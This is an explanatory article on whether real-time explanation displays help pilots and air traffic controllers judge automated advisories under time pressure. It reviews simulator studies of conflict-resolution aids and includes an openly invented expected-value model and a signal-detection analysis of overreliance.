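# Real-time explanation displays for pilots and air traffic controllers: benefits and costs under time pressure

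## What is an explanation display, and what is it supposed to do?

Some computer systems in cockpits and air traffic control rooms recommend an action but leave the decision to the user. Such a system is a decision aid, and each recommendation is an advisory. An explanation display is anything shown with an advisory that gives the reason for it or indicates how far to rely on it. Researchers have tested these displays with pilots and controllers, mostly in simulators, to find out whether they improve decisions when there is little time to read.

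Suppose a controller's radar screen shows two aircraft at the same altitude on converging courses, and the aid advises turning one of them 15 degrees to the right. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, presented controllers in Italy and Sweden with three versions of this kind of advisory. The simplest was a line on the screen marking the new heading, which left controllers to estimate how close the two aircraft would pass. The second added a diagram with red zones for the headings to avoid and green rings for speed. The third also had a text explanation, which included the passing distance. In one scenario, the advised turn was around 15 degrees and the intended gap was 6.6 nautical miles. Given that figure, a controller who is content with six miles can accept the advice at once, and one who prefers ten has a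 reason to change the turn.

### Two jobs and their time limits

An en-route controller manages a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross at or near cruising altitude. The main duty is to keep them apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a horizontal distance of 5 miles for en-route traffic below about 60,000 feet, and allows 3 miles in some areas at lower levels where surveillance is good enough (*Section 5. Radar Separation*). The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that (*Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*). Aircraft need only one of the two distances, so they may cross the same point on the map if their altitudes differ by the required amount. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a British study, gives the same figures, 5 nautical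 miles or 1,000 feet. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation, and the controller resolves it by giving one of the pilots a new heading or level.

Besides handling conflicts between aircraft, a controller takes over flights from neighbouring sectors, hands them on, and clears climbs and descents. In the simulations by Westin and colleagues, an automated agent did those routine tasks, so the controllers probably had more attention to spare for an explanation than they would in a busy sector.

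In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies and the other monitors. Keeping the aircraft under control comes first, and the pilots have to fit everything else around it, such as working through a failure, avoiding a storm, talking to controllers, and deciding whether to divert (land somewhere other than the planned destination).

Collision warnings have the shortest time limits. When two aircraft come dangerously close, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, this instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot should begin a corrective manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2½ if ACAS reverses the instruction or calls for a faster climb or descent. The pilot should comply even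 if a controller has instructed otherwise or the pilot doesn't believe there is a threat. ACAS therefore only barely counts as a decision aid, because the rule settles most of the decision beforehand.

Even so, the ACAS display includes an explanation of a sort, a red square that marks the other aircraft. The square may matter because ACAS can direct a pilot through the other aircraft's altitude, which is likely to look like a mistake. A preliminary alert, which carries no instruction to manoeuvre, can come earlier, up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots are more likely to have time to read an explanation then.

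Controllers usually have more time. According to SESAR JU, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management, ground-based conflict alerts give up to two minutes' warning, and the controller should assess the situation immediately. Aids that also propose a solution may start earlier. Westin and colleagues ran five minutes of traffic at double speed, so each scenario lasted two and a half minutes. The controller cannot spend all of the warning time reading, because the instruction still has to reach the pilot and the aircraft needs time to turn.

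A diversion generally leaves even more time, though low fuel, a spreading failure or a sick passenger may reduce it. The crew has to compare airports by weather, runway length, distance and help on the ground. This choice takes more explaining than a single turn, and often has more than one defensible answer.

### What the display can contain

Many experiments use the word "transparency" to mean how much of an aid's reasoning the screen shows. More transparency does not necessarily help the user understand more. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that a conflict detection tool could show a neural network's whole algorithm without improving the controller's understanding. It could also hide its workings and give a plain reason, such as "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes". This is a good example of a reason given as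 text because it is short, it uses the controller's own vocabulary, and the controller can check it against the radar.

The diagram with the red zones shows which headings other traffic rules out, whatever the aid recommends. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account of the same research project (MAHALO), Bonelli, Borst and colleagues call this domain transparency. They distinguish it from agent transparency, in which text messages give the aid's own rationale. The difference matters when the aid is wrong. If the radar data are sound, the controller can see that a faulty heading runs into a red zone, whereas a text reason from the same faulty calculation may still seem plausible.

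In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe a display they built that falls somewhere between the two. Their aid used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. A heat map showed the results of its search, with green areas for safe route changes and red areas for conflicting trajectories. The edges of the coloured areas also showed controllers how long they could delay a turn.

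A simpler way to show constraints is to mark the aircraft that matter. Procter and colleagues did this for Hawk, a rule-based aid, and Falcon, an aid that computes optimised plans. Controllers who watched Hawk at work noticed that it had flagged a pair of aircraft in which the one behind was closing at only 12 knots, which they considered no problem. From the marking, they could see where Hawk was too cautious. They had no traffic of their own to handle at the time.

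Falcon's display also showed the aid's plan as magenta lines. Falcon plans the routes of several aircraft together, so a turn that looks odd for one may make sense once the controller sees the others. Hawk computes only its next instruction, so there was no plan to draw, and controllers had to infer what it would do from a list of the instructions it had already given.

An explanation display can also show rejected alternatives, for users who already have another solution in mind. Hurter and colleagues put them in a storyboard, a row of images that showed the proposed solution step by step. The storyboard could include a less efficient solution for comparison, and another image showed what would be necessary if the controller did not act right away. For a diversion, the display could show a second airport and the reason it ranked lower, such as a runway too short for an aircraft with damaged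 brakes.

A confidence indication contains no reason for the advice. The aid might print "70%" beside the right turn. The figure is useful only if about seven in ten advisories with that label turn out to be correct, and even then the controller can't tell from it whether this one is. But it is much quicker to read than a storyboard.

### Relying on an aid and refusing it

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an aid and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Most of the difficulty is in judging the individual case. An aid that is right 95 times in 100 deserves heavy reliance in general, but none when it has overlooked an aircraft. Procter and colleagues say that controllers calibrate their trust through experience, by seeing an aid do well or badly over time. Controllers learn from this how reliable the aid is on average, and an explanation display should help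 them judge whether to rely on it in a particular case.

Following a wrong advisory is overreliance. Refusing a wrong one is a correct rejection, and refusing a right one is a false rejection. These terms require a standard of right and wrong that does not depend on the user's preferences. An advisory is wrong if it leaves 3 miles between aircraft where the rules require 5, but not just because it leaves 10 where the controller would have been happy with 6. Researchers use "conformance" to mean how closely an advisory matches what the controller would have done unaided. A controller may refuse a safe advisory because its conformance is low, or accept a poor one because its conformance is high. An experiment with no wrong advisories cannot measure overreliance or correct rejection.

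Experiments more often count how many advisories people accept, but this is a poor guide, as an invented example shows. Suppose an aid gives 100 advisories, 90 right and 10 wrong, first with only the heading and then with each of two explanation displays.

| | Heading alone | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted (of 90) | 80 | 83 | 82 |
| Wrong advisories accepted (of 10) | 5 | 9 | 1 |
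| All advisories accepted | 85 | 92 | 83 |
| Correct responses | 85 | 84 | 91 |

Display A raises acceptance but makes decisions slightly worse, while Display B improves decisions even though it lowers acceptance. Even the bottom row counts all errors equally, although in aviation some errors are more serious than others. Weighing errors against each other and against lost seconds requires a separate calculation.

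Acceptance can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the advice. Bonelli and colleagues recorded agreement separately because a controller short of time may have to accept a solution without agreeing with it. Acceptance is also not always a yes-or-no choice. In Westin and colleagues' study, a controller could accept an advisory unchanged, adjust the heading by about 5 degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. In the second of their two simulations, the controller could also reject the advisory outright.

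Questionnaires measure the decision even less directly. Hurter and colleagues asked for agreement with statements such as "I would like to use this tool in the future" and "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated". The answers matter to a designer, since people tend to ignore a tool they dislike. But users can like a display that slows them down, and someone who reports understanding an advisory may have understood a plausible explanation of a bad one. A harder test would be to change the traffic slightly and have controllers predict the aid's next advisory, or to insert a faulty advisory and record who notices. Hurter and colleagues also derived an index of acceptance from electrical activity over the left and right front of the brain. This index avoids the biases of a questionnaire, but it still measures how readily people accept a solution, regardless of its quality.

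Workload is the mental effort a task takes. Researchers measure it with ratings, physiological signals, or how well people manage a second task at the same time. Response time is a simpler measure, usually the number of seconds between when the advisory appears and when the user presses a button. It can be hard to interpret, because a fast response can come from a clear display or from a user who did not check the advisory.

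People are under time pressure when the time they have to respond is short for the work the decision requires, so no fixed number of seconds defines it. Half a minute is plenty for checking one heading but very little for comparing four airports. In the experiment by Hurter and colleagues, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, saw the solution and any explanation for 60 seconds (they could move on after 30), and then drew their own answer. This procedure is a fair way to find out what people make of a display, but it reveals much less about how they would use one while other traffic in the sector keeps moving.

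### Expected benefits and costs

Fennedy and colleagues asked controllers about eleven possible purposes for explanations, some of which, such as writing a report or learning from the aid, can wait until the traffic has gone. While aircraft are converging, the hoped-for benefits are narrower. The reason for an advisory may expose a mistake in it, such as overlooking an aircraft, and so lead the pilot or controller to reject it correctly. It may also stop them from rejecting a correct but surprising advisory. It might even save time, if reading the reason is quicker than working it out.

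Acceptance should then rise for good advice and fall for bad. Westin and colleagues agree in principle, but add that whether a solution is good depends partly on the controller's preferences. They would prefer designers to aim for understanding, so that users can judge whether a solution suits the situation, rather than for acceptance.

Reading an explanation takes attention away from other traffic or the flight instruments. Graphics can cover something important on the radar, and controllers who spoke to Hurter and colleagues also feared cognitive tunnelling, in which a person becomes absorbed in one problem and loses track of the rest. A convincing reason could make wrong advice harder to refuse. An explanation also takes up space on the screen even when nobody reads it.

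The balance should therefore depend on the situation. In the MAHALO project's design guidelines, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) expect explanations to help most when the aid and the controller would solve a problem differently, or when the controller does not understand the advice. When the two agree, there is less to explain, but both could still be wrong, for example if an aid trained to imitate a controller reproduces that controller's mistakes. Cocchioni and colleagues also say that in time-critical situations controllers generally want any workable solution and may not want to dig through layers of information to understand it. When a surprising advisory arrives late, an explanation would be especially useful, but the controller has little time to take it in. They suggest that showing the separation the advisory would produce is enough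 in such a case. For the 15-degree turn, that would mean putting "6.6 miles" next to the heading and keeping the diagram and the text until the controller is less busy.

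## How can the benefit and the cost be compared?

To compare the seconds that a diagram or text takes with the mistakes it prevents, we need to measure both in the same units. A simple expected-value model can do this. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The model here is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

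### Building the model

Let p be the chance that an advisory is wrong and L the loss from following a wrong one. Users reject some wrong advisories even without an explanation, so the gain from reading one depends on h, the increase in the rate of correct rejections. The expected gain is phL.

Suppose p is 0.05, h is 0.2 and L is 100 units. Of 1,000 advisories, 50 are wrong, and reading the explanations leads users to refuse 10 more of those 50. This saves 1,000 units, or 1 unit per advisory.

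Reading takes time on the 950 right advisories as well. If it adds t seconds, and each second costs the user's other tasks c units, the cost is tc. Four seconds at 0.1 units each come to 0.4, which leaves a gain of 0.6 whenever someone reads the explanation. If r, the chance of reading it, is 0.5, the net benefit is 0.3 units per advisory. (If the explanation saves time, t is negative and counts as a benefit.)

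The extra seconds can also make the response itself too late. Let m be the added chance of missing the deadline and D the loss if that happens. As long as users refuse right advisories no more often than before, the whole sum is:

net benefit per advisory = r(phL − tc − mD)

If m is 0.01 and D is 100, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 − 1), or −0.2. For every 1,000 explanations they read, users avoid 10 wrong advisories but miss 10 deadlines. The missed deadlines do as much harm as the wrong advisories would have done, so the time spent reading is a net loss. Since m probably grows as the time limit shortens, a display that helps a controller who has two minutes to spare could harm one who has twenty seconds.

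The gain equals the cost when p is (tc + mD) / hL, the break-even error rate. This is 0.4 / 20, or 2%, without the deadline and 1.4 / 20, or 7%, with it. The reading rate doesn't affect the break-even rate, because reading more often makes a gain or loss larger but can't change a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss.

The share of explanations that users read does matter once the model includes clutter. This cost, k, is subtracted outside the bracket because it applies to unread explanations too. If k is 0.1 and the deadline is again left out, the net benefit falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the display has a net cost if users read fewer than one explanation in six. If they read one in ten, the aid would have to be wrong more than 7% of the time for the display to have a net benefit.

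*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) gives a more general version of this comparison, based on work in the 1990s for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion at NASA's Mission Control. The method compares the expected result of the best action with and without an extra piece of information, then allows for the delay while someone reviews it. Information that would not change the action has zero value. Explaining the correct advisories in the example therefore brings no gain, because the user would have accepted them anyway.

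Their cost of delay also depends on the fault and the action, whereas c above is the same for every second. If propellant fails during an engine burn, for instance, the chance of an explosion changes as the burn goes on, so a constant c is a poor fit for an emergency.

Horvitz and Barry intended a computer to do this calculation in real time and choose what to show. Their method relies on a reference model that has all the sensor data. A decision aid that has missed an aircraft has no such reference, so it would calculate that an explanation has no value just when the controller needs one. They also had no measurements of how much harm clutter does, and hoped psychologists would supply them.

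### When wrong advice is rare

An experiment needs enough wrong advisories to measure how people respond to them. If an aid is wrong 1% of the time, about three in four participants who see 30 advisories will see no errors. Researchers therefore use much higher error rates. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated aid that erred on 20% of tasks, so that it would be about as accurate as people working alone. The aid in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) was wrong in 5 of 19 cases, or 26%.

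The same invented display, without the clutter cost, gives very different results at different error rates:

| Wrong advisories | Net benefit, no deadline | Net benefit, with deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 5% | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 20% | +1.8 | +1.3 |

The display's benefit depends directly on the base rate of wrong advice, which differs between the laboratory and the job. An experimenter who used a 20% error rate would find a clear benefit even with the deadline, but an airline or control centre that bought the display for an aid with a 1% error rate would be worse off.

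Putting the operational error rate into the formula corrects only part of the difference, because h and r may change too. People who have met one mistake in every five advisories have good reason to watch for the next. Attention may also fade with use. In an online experiment reported in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), 47 people each made 50 decisions with advice from an aid. Over the series, they agreed with the aid more, followed more of its wrong advice and took less time. The same happened among those who worked in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. A short trial may therefore overstate how much an explanation will help after months of use.

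However, rare mistakes may be serious. If the aid errs on 1% of advisories but L is 500 instead of 100, phL is back at 1 unit, as in the original example. D may be just as large, though, because a controller who responds too late to a conflict can lose separation, just like one who follows a bad heading.

### Better judgement or more caution

The explanation may raise correct rejections by 0.2 either by helping users tell wrong advice from right or by making them suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell two kinds of event apart, separates these effects.

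In a simple model, each advisory arouses some suspicion, on average more when it is wrong, and the controller refuses it when the suspicion passes a threshold. The usual assumption is that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means that the controller is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and moving the threshold does not change it.

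Each rejection rate has a position on a standard bell curve, called z, and d′ is the z for wrong advice minus the z for right advice. A rate of 50% has a z of 0 and a rate of 10% has a z of −1.28, so someone who rejects half the wrong advisories and a tenth of the right ones has a d′ of 1.28. The table compares this person with users of two invented explanations. Its last two columns assume 1,000 advisories, of which 5% are wrong.

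| | Wrong advice refused | Right advice refused | d′ | Correct rejections | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 25 | 95 |
| Explanation that helps users spot mistakes | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 35 | 95 |
| Explanation that makes users wary | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 35 | 209 |

Both explanations have an h of 0.2, and the net-benefit formula does not distinguish them because it treats false rejections as constant. The wary users have mainly lowered their threshold for rejecting advisories, with hardly any improvement in judgement. They reject 114 more right advisories to catch 10 more wrong ones. If catching a wrong advisory is worth 100 units, this is worthwhile only if a false rejection costs less than about 9 units, even if reading takes no time. The limit would have been about 42 units if 20% of the advisories had been wrong, so an experiment with a high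 error rate overstates the value of general caution as well.

The consequences of a false rejection vary a good deal. A controller who refuses a safe heading may lose only the time needed to find another one, but a pilot who refuses a correct collision-avoidance instruction could hit the other aircraft.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, combine the same elements: the rates of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. They wanted to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, but they note that the method can also compare modes of automation. Applying it to an explanation display requires both rejection rates from the experiment, each measured over enough cases. With six wrong advisories per person, one changed response moves that person's rate by 17 percentage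 points.

### The effort of checking

The reading rate r depends partly on the user, who decides whether an explanation is worth the trouble. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) contains a short formula for a similar decision, whether to accept advice or work out the answer alone. Someone who wants the best result after allowing for effort should accept the advice if

P(aid right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (value of a right decision + loss from a wrong one).

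Suppose the value of a right decision and the loss from a wrong one add up to 100 units, and the effort of deciding alone counts as 5 units. A controller who is right 95% of the time when deciding alone should then accept any advice that is at least 90% likely to be right. Some overreliance is therefore a reasonable way to save effort, at least from the user's point of view, though passengers might count the loss as larger.

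Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to explanations. Users could accept the advice, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. An explanation should reduce overreliance if checking takes much less work than doing the task, but make no difference if it takes as much.

In a test of this, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The aid named an exit, and in some conditions it also drew its path through the maze. When the aid was wrong, the drawn path went through a wall. Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed wrong advice, but the group was too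 small to establish that the rate would stay at zero.

People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This suggests that pilots and controllers, who have far more at stake, would check more carefully than online workers. But each second they spend checking also matters more, and the experiments varied effort and reward but not deadlines. In the experiments, the explanation for a wrong answer also always contained a visible fault.

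Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify a decision aid's advice. A faithful account of how the aid reached its answer doesn't help if the user still can't tell whether the answer is right. Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning the person and the aid together do better than either alone.

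Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the advice. All five that did showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three people did as well with only the advice and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were public. One of the five successes was the maze study, so it isn't independent support for their theory. Complementary performance is also a stricter test than a positive net benefit, since an explanation can prevent serious mistakes even if the aid alone would have scored higher.

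Fok and Weld's argument applies quite well to aviation. A heading that runs into a red zone is like a path through a wall, and a controller who spots it still has to find a better one. Diversions are harder because the crew has to compare airports. Fok and Weld predict that people could judge which of three exits is nearest if they were shown the shortest path to each, but that showing only one path would not help. They did not test this, but the same logic suggests that describing the merits of one airport does little to help a crew judge whether it is the best choice.

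An explanation may help even if it doesn't allow a complete check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but by less than full explanations did. In one of its two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

The effect of difficulty is less settled. In an experiment by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 200 people read short biographies and chose among five professions with advice from a machine-learning model. About half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model. The highlights reduced overreliance on the model when decisions were easy, but this effect disappeared as decisions became harder, and the highlights may have increased overreliance on the hardest ones.

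This result seems to contradict the maze result because "hard" means something different in each study. A large maze takes more searching but still has one clear answer, which the drawn path makes easy to check. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one but fits several professions, and a highlighted word does not show which is right. Predicting whether two aircraft will pass too close is more like the maze task if the radar data are good, while choosing between two imperfect airports is more like the biography task.

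It is unclear how often checking an explanation takes little work outside the laboratory. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, doubt that the conditions of the maze study are common in real applications, and note that most such experiments use simple tasks and lay participants.

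Making checks easier may also not be enough. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of people who learn from one another, easier checking did not by itself reduce the losses from poor reliance. Letting people see that others checked did much more to reduce them. The people were simulated, but controllers who work side by side can probably see some of each other's habits.

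In interviews with Zhang and his co-authors, pilots said that they would not trust an aid blindly, but that having to question every recommendation would burden them more than it helped. The model partly supports this view. In the example with a deadline, reading half of all explanations at random lost 0.2 units per advisory. Suppose instead that a pilot reads an explanation only when the advice looks odd, which happens for one advisory in ten, and that a fifth of those odd-looking advisories are wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot gains 0.1 × (4 − 0.4 − 1) = 0.26 units per advisory. But the pilot would still follow a wrong advisory that looked plausible, without reading its explanation.

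## Do explanations change how controllers respond to conflict advisories?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology, later with colleagues at Linköping University, have tested explanation displays for conflict advisories since at least 2014. They have found no general effect on whether people accept the advice. In their largest experiment, extra information tended to make controllers view advice more favourably when it already suited them and less favourably when it did not.

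### How the solution space diagram works

The diagram with red zones and green rings is the solution space diagram. It appears when the controller selects an aircraft and marks the headings and speeds that would bring that aircraft within 5 miles of another if neither changed course again. The aid draws its advisory on top of the diagram, which doesn't recommend anything itself.

To work out a red zone, start with a circle of 5 miles' radius around the other aircraft, its protected zone. Then subtract the other aircraft's velocity from the selected aircraft's. The result is the relative velocity, which describes how the selected aircraft moves as seen from the other one. If the line of this motion crosses the circle, the two will pass less than 5 miles apart. The lines that only just touch the circle form the edges of a cone. Each edge meets a radius of the circle at a right angle, so when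 the aircraft are d miles apart, the angle between an edge and the line joining the aircraft is

half-angle = arcsin(5/d).

This is about 5.7 degrees at 50 miles and 14.5 degrees at 20.

The cone contains forbidden relative velocities, but a controller assigns actual headings and speeds. Adding the other aircraft's velocity converts the relative velocities to actual ones, which shifts the cone across the diagram without changing its shape. On the diagram, direction from the centre is heading, distance from the centre is speed, and the green rings mark the limits of the speeds the aircraft can fly. The red zone is the part of the cone between the rings. Each nearby aircraft adds its own red zone.

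Suppose one aircraft is flying north at 450 knots, and another, 50 miles to the north-east at the same altitude, is flying west at the same speed. They will collide unless somebody acts. Because their speeds are equal, turning the first aircraft by 10 degrees changes the direction of its motion relative to the second by only 5 degrees. It must therefore turn by twice the angle by which its relative motion needs to change.

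| Distance apart | Half-angle of the cone | Smallest turn that leaves 5 miles | Time left without a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 miles | 5.7° | 11.5° | 4.7 minutes |
| 20 miles | 14.5° | 29° | 1.9 minutes |
| 10 miles | 30° | 60° | 0.9 minutes |

Time spent reading an explanation also matters more when the aircraft are closer together. Ten seconds of reading adds about 0.4 degrees to the turn if the aircraft are 50 miles apart, but about 3 degrees if they are 20 miles apart. Changing speed instead is rarely practical here. Even at 50 miles, the first aircraft would have to slow to about 368 knots or accelerate to about 550, and an airliner at cruising altitude usually can't do either.

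The edge of the red zone marks a gap of exactly 5 miles. At a distance of 50 miles, a turn of about 15 degrees would leave a gap of 6.6 miles, and a turn of about 23 degrees would leave 10. Both headings are outside the red zone, so the controller can see from the diagram that they are legal, but has to estimate the gap unless the text gives it.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own

The Delft group's interest in explanations grew out of its work on conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with 16 experienced controllers. Each controller first resolved the same conflict four times without knowing that it was a repeat. Later, a simulated aid, which calculated no advice itself, presented either the controller's own solution or a colleague's different but also safe one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster,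 but they still disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases.

One possible reason was that the display did not clearly show the aid's goal. The MAHALO experiment varied conformance and the amount of explanation.

### The MAHALO experiment

In a 2022 study, Westin and colleagues tested 34 working controllers and excluded two because of faulty data. That left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 21 and 16.5 years of experience respectively. In the first session, each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic scenarios repeated six times. They used the aid in a second session, four weeks later in Sweden and six weeks later in Italy.

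The aid gave three kinds of advisory:

- Personal advisories imitated the individual controller. A neural network did not have enough data to learn one person's habits, so the researchers built these by hand from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.
- Group advisories came from a neural network that learned from images of the solution space diagram and the solutions controllers had chosen. It had 720 examples for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which reused the Italian data.
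- Optimised advisories ignored the controllers' habits. They came from a formula in which other aircraft repel an aircraft and its destination attracts it. A learning program adjusted how much separation the formula aimed for and how far ahead it looked, so as to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Each kind appeared with the heading line alone, with the line and the diagram, and with the line, diagram and text. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees in scenario B.

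The researchers recorded three behavioural measures: whether controllers accepted or changed the advisory, how long they took, and how far the final gap between the aircraft differed from the advised one. Controllers also rated their agreement, workload and understanding, and how similar the advisory was to their own solution.

The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any of them. It had a detectable effect only in combination with the type of advice, and only on agreement ratings in the Italian scenario B, where agreement with group advisories rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell.

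Conformance had clearer effects, but they did not all favour personal advice:

| | Agreement ratings | What controllers typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised advice above personal and group | Accepted optimised advice unchanged, nudged the other two |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference between kinds of advice | No significant difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised advice above group | Accepted personal advice unchanged, often altered the other two |
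| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group advice above optimised | Accepted personal and group advice unchanged, often altered optimised advice |

Response time depended on the kind of advice only in the Swedish scenario A, where controllers answered personal advisories faster than group ones. Workload ratings differed only in the Italian scenario B, where they rose as conformance fell, although no two conditions differed significantly from each other.

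The results are mixed partly because "optimised" advisories differed between the two countries. In Italy, they came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed to keep aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 miles apart. In Sweden, they came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 miles. By the time the Swedish advisories appeared, many controllers had probably chosen their own solution. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do.

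The personal advisories also did not closely match each controller's own way of working. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each scenario, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much room they left. In the Italian scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the advice modelled on them.

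### Why more information could lower agreement

Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave between aircraft. Westin and colleagues calculated each controller's average gap in the first session, then split the controllers into two halves by how close that average was to the gap the optimised advisory aimed for.

In the Italian scenario B, with the diagram and text on the screen, the median controller in the closer half did not change the advised gap, while the median controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles. The closer half also accepted the advice more readily. With less information on the screen, the differences were in the same direction but were not significant.

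The extra information probably made the intended gap easier to see, exposing a mismatch that a controller looking at only a line could miss. Agreement ratings in the Italian scenario A fit this account. The farther half agreed with the advice more than the closer half did when shown only the line, but less when shown the full explanation, although this second difference was not significant.

If this account is right, the controllers used the explanation to judge whether the advice suited them, so lower acceptance does not mean that the explanation failed. But the traffic may not have benefited, because a 7.7-mile gap is already legal and a wider one usually requires a larger turn.

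The evidence for this account is fairly weak. With seven measures, three levels of explanation and four sets of runs, there were 84 possible comparisons between the two halves. About four would reach significance by chance, and eleven did. Six of these were with the full explanation, which fits the account, but four were with only the line. The comparisons also test how the halves differed at each level, not whether adding information changed the difference. In the Italian scenario B, the halves were barely distinct, since everyone in the closer half was within 1.0 mile of the advised gap and the farther half began at 1.1 miles.

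### How much the null result supports

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With 14 controllers, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which would require nearly four in five controllers to change in the same direction. With 18 controllers, about three in four would have to do so. The experiment would probably have missed a benefit to a modest majority of controllers, or a delay of a second or two for most of them.

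For acceptance and understanding, the test compared all nine combinations at once, which does not isolate the effect of explanation. The follow-up comparisons that Westin and colleagues report are between different kinds of advice at the same level of explanation. Their evidence on the separate effect of explanation is therefore stronger for agreement and response time than for acceptance.

The advice also needed little explanation. When the display showed only the heading line, the middle half of the Swedish controllers' ratings of how well they understood personal advice fell between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Each run contained one conflict between two aircraft at the same altitude, and by the end, controllers had met each of the two conflicts 15 times, counting the first session. The researchers rotated the traffic to disguise the repeats, but even controllers who did not recognise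 a conflict had plenty of practice with its geometry. An explanation might matter more for an unfamiliar problem or one that involves several aircraft.

The conditions also hid some of the drawbacks of reading the explanations. The automated agent did the routine work, and the simulator paused after each response while the controller filled in the ratings, so nothing else built up in the meantime. The controllers also knew they would have to rate their understanding, which may have led them to read more carefully than they would at work. According to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*, the simulator could model wind and pilots' delays in responding, but the project left out some of the simulator's features to keep the experiment controlled.

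Most importantly, the researchers did not plant any errors in the advice. The null result therefore applies only to whether controllers accept workable advice, and it cannot be used to estimate h, the expected-value model's term for the increase in correct rejections.

### Smaller experiments

Participants had more to do in an earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). Westin, Borst and Hilburn had nine trainee controllers direct all the traffic in a sector at double speed while a simulated aid advised on one conflict. The trainees had finished a year of basic training and were just starting to learn on the job.

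The solution space diagram came in two versions. One was a band that showed the forbidden headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other was the whole red triangle, which showed the forbidden headings at every speed the aircraft could fly. Trainees could get the same information from the band by scrolling through the speeds, but they had to piece it together in their heads.

The trainees accepted 26 of 36 advisories, with no difference between the displays. They accepted 14 of the 18 that followed their own earlier solutions and 12 of the 18 that followed a colleague's, which was not a significant difference. When the advice came from a colleague's solution, the median response took 13.3 seconds with the triangle and 10.2 with the band. That gap could easily be chance, but a real delay of three seconds would matter, because at the closing speed in the example above it brings the aircraft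 about half a mile nearer to each other.

The trainees' opinions of the triangle were much more favourable than their behaviour suggested. They found it more cluttered, but they preferred it and said it made the reason for a solution easier to understand. The researchers had told them that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Trainees who believed this had no safety reason to check the advice, so understanding it better was unlikely to change their decisions. In a companion experiment, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, and some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

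Westin's thesis points out another complication. The researchers had based the personal advisories on solutions that trainees chose while using the band. With the triangle, trainees made more use of speed changes, so the old solutions may no longer have matched their preferences. In other words, a display can alter what a controller wants to do as well as how the controller judges the advice. (*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, from 2016, covers the same nine trainees and is not separate evidence.)

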